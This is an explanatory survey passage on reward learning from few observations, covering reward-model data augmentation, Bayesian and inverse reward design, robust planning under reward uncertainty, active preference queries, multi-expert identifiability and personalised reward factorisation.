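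Each reward model was used to choose the best of 16 answers, which a separate reward model then scored. On a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, the average score rose from 1.43 without the extra data to 2.20 with eight times as much data. Generating new answers as text and fine-tuning the whole model on them reached 1.93. Even with 100 original pairs, expanding the data fourfold raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93.

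Like a kernel, the new embeddings add the assumption that answers with similar embeddings deserve similar rewards. They contain no new evidence about what people want. How the method measures similarity matters, because adding noise directly to the original embeddings raised the score only to 1.46. Tao and colleagues proved that the new pairs keep the right order if the noise and the decoding errors are small compared with the original difference in reward. Pairs of answers that people found almost equally good are therefore the most likely to be mislabelled.

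*GFRIEND* (Zhao, Bai and Zhao, 2025) describes its method as few-shot, but the method uses 3,000 labelled pairs. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on written reasoning. The model then produced several judgments with reasons for each pair, without seeing the label. They used the label to mark each judgment correct or incorrect, then paired every correct judgment with every incorrect one. If two of five judgments are correct, one human label produces six training pairs.

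The model then learned to make the correct judgments more probable than the incorrect ones. Pairs got more weight if the model had written both judgments confidently, as measured by the probability it gave their words, so training put the most emphasis on correcting confident mistakes.

On RewardBench, accuracy rose from 65.0 percent for the original model to 80.4 percent. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the same 3,000 pairs scored 61.2 percent. That reward model seems to be a weak comparison, because it scored 46.7 and 44.2 percent on two other benchmarks, worse than guessing. In another test, the full method scored 83.9 percent, but removing either the sampled reasoning or the extra weights reduced its score to between 66 and 68 percent.

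Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GRAM for a new task with 1,000 to 3,000 labelled pairs, but only after training it on a much larger general dataset. The model first learns to write two different answers to each prompt, which needs no preference labels. It then learns to predict which of two answers people prefer. Both stages used 400,000 pairs from the general dataset, with the labels hidden in the first stage.

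The second stage also limits how confident the model can become. Instead of a target probability of 1 for the preferred answer, it uses 0.9, which turns the loss for one comparison into

$$L = -\ln \sigma(\Delta r) + 0.1\,\Delta r$$

where Δr is the difference between the model's scores for the preferred answer and the other one. This loss is smallest when the gap is about 2.2, so repeated training on one comparison no longer widens the gap without limit.

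With 3,000 labelled pairs of summaries, GRAM predicted 75.6 percent of preferences correctly. A reward model trained on all 92,000 pairs reached 77.8 percent.

| Method | Labelled examples | Additional help |
|---|---|---|
| Activation reward model | 12 to 130 per category | Search for useful attention heads |
| Noise in compressed embeddings | 100 or 1,000 pairs in the small-data tests | New embeddings with the original labels |
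| GFRIEND | 3,000 pairs | Fine-tuning on reasoning, and the model's own judgments |
| GRAM | 1,000 to 3,000 pairs per task | 400,000 general pairs |

### Prior knowledge or examples?

A model can score highly after a few examples without having learned much from them. Qwen scored 72.0 percent on RewardBench before it saw any examples and 77.2 percent after, so the examples can account for only about 5 points. Part of that gain could come from the examples helping Qwen understand the question. When scored by its probability of "Yes" with nothing inserted, Qwen performed at chance, although it could clearly recognise many of the better answers when asked in another way.

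Training on reversed labels would separate these effects. If a method scores 77 percent with the real labels and still scores 77 percent with reversed ones, the labels contributed nothing and the examples only conveyed the type of task. If its score falls to 23 percent, it followed the labels both times. PreferenceHack comes close to such a test, since its labels favoured long answers, which contradicted Qwen's existing preference, and they changed most of Qwen's choices.

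In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the number of labels fixed and varied the earlier training. Each model learned from 5,000 labelled summary pairs, but three of them first trained on 100,000 unlabelled pairs of answers.

| Unlabelled training data | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| General, with summaries removed | 67.4% |
| General, including summaries | 71.6% |
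| Summaries only | 74.7% |

Prior training therefore added between 11 and 18 points without any new information about which summaries people prefer. The experiment doesn't show how much the 5,000 labels added, because it didn't test the same models with fewer labels or none. Varying both the pretraining and the number of labels would also show whether better pretraining reduces the number of labels needed or only raises accuracy by the same amount regardless of how many labels are used.

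Tests of adaptation should include preferences that are rare in ordinary text. If most people want accurate and polite answers, a model that already favours such answers can appear to adapt well. If Alice prefers answers with few adverbs and no numbered lists, the model's existing preferences help much less, and its accuracy depends more on what it learned from her choices.

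## Acting and asking when the reward is still uncertain

Fitting a reward model to a few observations usually produces a single reward, although many others fit just as well. A robot can instead keep all the rewards that fit, consider all of them when choosing actions, and ask questions that help rule some out.

### Keeping every reward that fits

The feasible set contains all the reward functions consistent with the evidence. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) treats each observation as a constraint. If Alice prefers "intact, right" to "broken, right", the set contains every reward that scores the intact vase at least as high as the broken one. A second comparison adds another constraint, and only the rewards that satisfy both remain. Lazzati and Metelli say that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from this set and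 treat it as the true one.

People make mistakes, so one choice rarely rules out a reward completely. Bayesian IRL therefore gives each reward a probability. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, multiplied a prior over rewards by the likelihood of the expert's actions:

$$P(R \mid O) \propto P(R)\,\exp\Big(\alpha \sum_i Q^*(s_i, a_i, R)\Big)$$

O is the list of observed states and actions, and α measures how reliably the expert chooses well. Q* is the return under reward R from taking action a_i in state s_i and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose two rewards are equally probable at first, one that ignores the vase and one that subtracts 3 for breaking it. If α is 1 and Alice has two equally short routes, only one of which breaks the vase, she avoids it 50 percent of the time under the first reward and 95 percent under the second. After she avoids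 the vase once, the probability that she cares about it is 66 percent. After she avoids it five times, the probability is 96 percent.

Probabilistic methods still need assumptions about similarity, which the prior can supply. For adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior that linked the rewards of neighbouring states, such as two states that differ only in whether a door is locked.

### Planning for the worst candidate

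*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) applied this kind of uncertainty to rewards that people write by hand. In its example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward that works well on maps with only dirt, grass and targets. The robot is then used on a map where the shortest route crosses lava, which she never considered. If the robot optimises her reward as written, it may drive into the lava.

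Inverse reward design treats the written reward as an observation. It assumes that the engineer probably wrote something that produces good behaviour in the environment she had in mind:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde{\phi}\big)$$

Here w̃ is the list of weights she wrote, w is the list that reflects what she really wants, and φ̃ holds the average features of the behaviour that her written reward produces on the training map. That map has no lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is 0 and the true weight on lava has no effect on the probability. The robot therefore stays as uncertain about the lava weight as it was under the prior, while the behaviour on dirt and grass narrows down the other weights.

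The exact calculation would require planning with every reward the engineer could have written. In one of their approximations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat her reward as if it were β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces, and run maximum-entropy IRL on them.

To plan a route, the robot samples possible reward weights and scores each step by the lowest value any sampled reward gives it. Some of the sampled rewards penalise lava, so the robot goes around it. In small grid worlds where 5 percent of the test map was lava, the robot entered lava less often with this method than when it took the written reward literally. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot would also avoid a pot of gold if there had been none in training.

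### Where caution and averaging disagree

Suppose a household robot can take a shortcut across an unfamiliar surface or go the long way round. Its observations fit two rewards, one that treats the surface as ordinary floor and one that treats it as wet paint.

| Route | Reward if floor | Reward if paint | Average | Lowest reward | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
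| Long way | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A robot that maximises the lowest reward takes the long way, but one that maximises the average takes the shortcut if both candidates are equally probable. It would switch to the long way only if the probability of paint rose above 62.5 percent.

The last column shows how far each route can fall short of the better one. Crossing wet paint earns 3 less than going round, and going round an ordinary floor earns 5 less than crossing it. Lazzati and Metelli propose minimising this worst-case loss in their work on robustness. Under their rule, a robot that has to commit to one route takes the shortcut, so two rules that both plan for the worst case can lead to different routes. They also use the smallest achievable worst-case loss to measure how uninformative the evidence is for a task. If it is too high, developers should collect more evidence before letting the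 robot act.

Another weakness of maximising the lowest reward is that the choice depends on where each reward has its zero. If we subtract 10 from both numbers in the floor column and 2 from both in the paint column, the better route under each reward stays the same. But the shortcut now scores 0 in both columns, while the long way scores −5 and 3, so the cautious robot switches to the shortcut.

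Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measured every candidate reward from a common reference point. Setting the starting state's value to 0 encourages the robot to stay there when it is very uncertain. Using the average features from training as the reference point worked best in their tests, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps.

Which route has the higher average depends on the scale of the rewards but not on their zero points. If the paint reward were ten times as large, the long way would have the higher average, 27.5 compared with 15, even though Alice would still prefer the same route under each reward.

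### Planning with the average reward

Ramachandran and Amir proved that planning with the mean of the candidate rewards, called the centroid, minimises the expected loss. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, where each weight reflects how often and how soon the policy takes a given action in a given state. A policy's average return over all candidate rewards therefore equals its return under the mean reward, so the robot has to plan only once.

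This is a good rule if the probabilities reflect real knowledge of what people want and average performance is what matters. It is less suitable when a rare mistake would be disastrous and the candidates don't penalise that mistake enough.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, looked for a fair average when nobody has such knowledge. They proved that giving equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1 can favour some policies over others before the expert has demonstrated anything. Their alternative gives every deterministic policy equal weight in the expert's environment, although this balance may not hold in a new one.

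For an expert who always acts optimally, the resulting centroid is

$$r(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the expert visited } s \text{ and took } a \\ 0 & \text{if the expert visited } s \text{ and took another action} \\ 1/A & \text{if the expert never visited } s \end{cases}$$

where A is the number of available actions. With five actions, everything in an unvisited state gets 0.2. This is very close to the reward of 1 and 0 in SQIL, and to the degenerate reward. An even average over every table of rewards that fits a demonstration therefore adds almost nothing to the demonstration.

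In the simulations, an expert on a 10 by 10 grid moved right for a few steps and then stopped. In the new environment, every arrow action moved the agent in the opposite direction. The policy that planned with the centroid mostly repeated the expert's actions in the squares the expert had visited. If the expert had pressed "right" to reach something on the right, each repetition would now move the agent away from it.

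Lazzati and Metelli compared this policy with one that imitates the expert as closely as possible and found the two similar. They gave the algorithm complete knowledge of the expert's policy in the visited states and didn't measure success under a true reward, so the simulations show how the average behaves but aren't evidence that it transfers well. The method is limited to tabular rewards for now.

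### Questions that cut the set

When the candidates disagree about something important, the robot can ask. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, describe this geometrically for a linear reward. With n features, each possible set of weights is a point in an n-dimensional space. Suppose two options differ in their features by a list of numbers q, and Alice prefers the first option. Her weights w must then satisfy

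$$q \cdot w \ge 0$$

The points where q · w is 0 form a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. Her answer rules out every point on one side of it.

For example, suppose Alice's reward depends only on how many vases stay intact and how many minutes the robot saves, and both weights are positive. Only the ratio of the weights affects her choices, so the feasible set is a range of directions from 0 to 90 degrees. The robot asks whether she would rather keep one more vase or save one minute. If she chooses the vase, its weight is at least that of a minute, and the range shrinks to 45 degrees. The robot then asks her to choose between one vase and 2.4 minutes, and her answer cuts the range to 22.5 degrees. After five such questions in total, the range is 2.8 degrees.

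The methods that Shi and Knox recommend need a number of questions at most proportional to n log(nR/ε), where R is the size of the initial region of weights and ε is the desired precision. The framework constructs pairs of outcomes whose comparison cuts the remaining region near its centre, so it isn't limited to comparisons in an existing dataset. PReF similarly chooses the pair whose comparison is most uncertain.

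The guarantee assumes that every answer is correct. If Alice clicks on the wrong option once, the robot permanently discards her true weights, whereas under the Bradley–Terry model the mistake would only make them less probable. Shi and Knox report no experiments, so it is unknown how well the method works with people who are tired or unsure.

### What several experts reveal

Demonstrations from different environments can also shrink the feasible set. With a discount factor of 0.9, Alice's reward could include a loss of 9 on stepping onto the rug and a gain of 10 one step later without changing her behaviour. For someone with the same reward but a discount factor of 0.5, the later gain is worth only 5, so stepping onto the rug brings a net loss of 4. If that person crosses the rug as readily as bare floor, the robot can rule out this loss and gain.

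Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a test that developers can run. A single maximum-entropy expert leaves one number undetermined for every state. Two experts who share a reward identify it, apart from an added constant, exactly when

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_A} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_A} \end{pmatrix} = 2S - 1$$

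S is the number of states, I is the identity matrix, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the experts' discount factors. Each T contains the probabilities of moving between states after one action in one expert's environment. The rank is the number of independent equations that follow from the experts having the same reward. A room with 50 states has 100 unknowns, and the test requires 99 independent equations. If both experts have the same environment and discount factor, the rank is at most 50, so the second expert adds no information about the reward.

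Some preferences can't be inferred however many experts are observed. If Alice likes sunny days, her behaviour won't show it, because she can't change the weather. Not knowing this does no harm if the robot can't change the weather either. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which a reward that fits two experts can train an optimal agent for a third environment, even if it isn't the true reward.

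A smaller set of features makes the reward easier to identify. However, these results assume that all the experts want the same thing and that the algorithm knows each expert's full policy, which is far more evidence than a few observations provide.

### Keeping uncertainty about a new user

Other users' data can help to interpret a new user's few comparisons even when people want different things. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* introduced Variational Reward Factorization in April 2026, which represents each user as a probability distribution over positions in a shared space of preferences. The method scores answers using shared features, as LoRe and PReF do, but gets the user's weights on those features from this distribution.

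A network turns each of the user's comparisons into a Gaussian distribution with a mean and a variance. The method combines these distributions, giving more influence to those with less variance. In one dimension, a distribution with mean 2 and variance 1 and another with mean 5 and variance 4 combine into one with mean 2.6 and variance 0.8. The weight on each shared feature depends on how close the combined distribution is to one the model has learned for that feature.

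The variance after combining doesn't depend on whether the comparisons agree. Two contradictory comparisons reduce it as much as two consistent ones if the network gave them the same individual variances.

Training also reduces the model's confidence when the difference between two answers varies across the shared features. If two equally weighted features give differences of 3 and −1, the average is 1. The usual formula then predicts a 73 percent chance that the user prefers the first answer, while this method predicts 65 percent.

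The table compares accuracy for users who were not in the training data. The Reddit tests used the dataset with 150 comparisons for each user in the training data.

| Data | One reward for everybody | LoRe | Variational Reward Factorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial people with very different tastes | 90.5% | 88.6% | 95.1% |
| Reddit summaries | 60.4% | 61.0% | 62.4% |
| PRISM | 60.2% | 59.7% | 61.6% |

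The gains on real people are small. On PRISM, another personalised method scored 60.8 percent, and the standard deviations between runs were 0.5 to 0.9 points. The advantage over the best competitor was largest, at 1.9 points, with a single comparison from the new user. That analysis left out PReF because its results were unstable.

The probabilities improved more clearly than the choices. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 8.4 percentage points with the single reward to 2.7. On the Reddit data in the table, it rose slightly, from 11.6 to 12.2 points.

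### When every candidate is wrong

All these methods measure uncertainty only among rewards the model can express. If the model lacks a feature that matters, the candidate rewards can agree and still be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that inverse reward design would probably fail if the robot described terrain by its red, green and blue values, because no weighted sum of those values is likely to match the true reward.

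For example, suppose grass is pure green, lava is pure red, and the target is yellow, which is red plus green. If the evidence establishes that grass is worth −0.2 and the target is worth 1, the weight on green must be −0.2 and the weight on red must be 1.2. Every remaining candidate then gives lava 1.2, more than the target. Planning for the worst candidate or averaging over the candidates doesn't help, because they all give lava the same value.

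Well-chosen questions can also hide the problem. Each question cuts through the middle of the remaining region of weights, so some weights survive whichever answer Alice gives. Her answers therefore never conflict, which Shi and Knox list as an advantage, but they would stay consistent with a linear reward even if her preferences weren't linear. To test the features, developers would have to add questions for which all the remaining weights imply the same answer, and see whether Alice gives it.

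One reply is to use richer features. In a harder test, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described each square by 50 raw sensor readings and gave the robot no lava detector. Lava produced unusual readings, and some of the rewards that fitted the evidence penalised them, so the cautious robot still tended to avoid it. The cautious and literal robots both did worse when the written reward relied on a classifier that recognised only dirt, grass and targets. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for a target. The cautious robot had to infer weights on the sensor readings from behaviour planned with the classifier's labels. Those labels are a non-linear function of the readings, which made it harder to find a good linear reward and to estimate the uncertainty around it.

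Richer features also leave more to learn. In Shi and Knox's framework, going from 4 features to 50 raises the limit on the number of questions more than twelvefold. A cautious robot with more features may find more things to avoid. At the extreme, where every state has its own reward, the true reward is among those the robot considers possible, but it can infer almost nothing about other states from the ones it has observed.

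*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows rewards more complex than linear ones because it assumes only that developers have a prior over rewards and can approximately update it. The prior still has to give some probability to a reward close to the true one.

Developers can also try to find the missing features before fitting any weights. Shi and Knox start from a list of objectives and repeatedly ask why each one matters, so that "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both become "minimise time". They then look for measurable outcomes that capture each objective. This may uncover features a designer would have missed, but people often don't mention things their surroundings already provide.

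Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential. A robot can also ask for feature traces when its features explain a person's behaviour poorly, although one or two observations may be too few to detect this.
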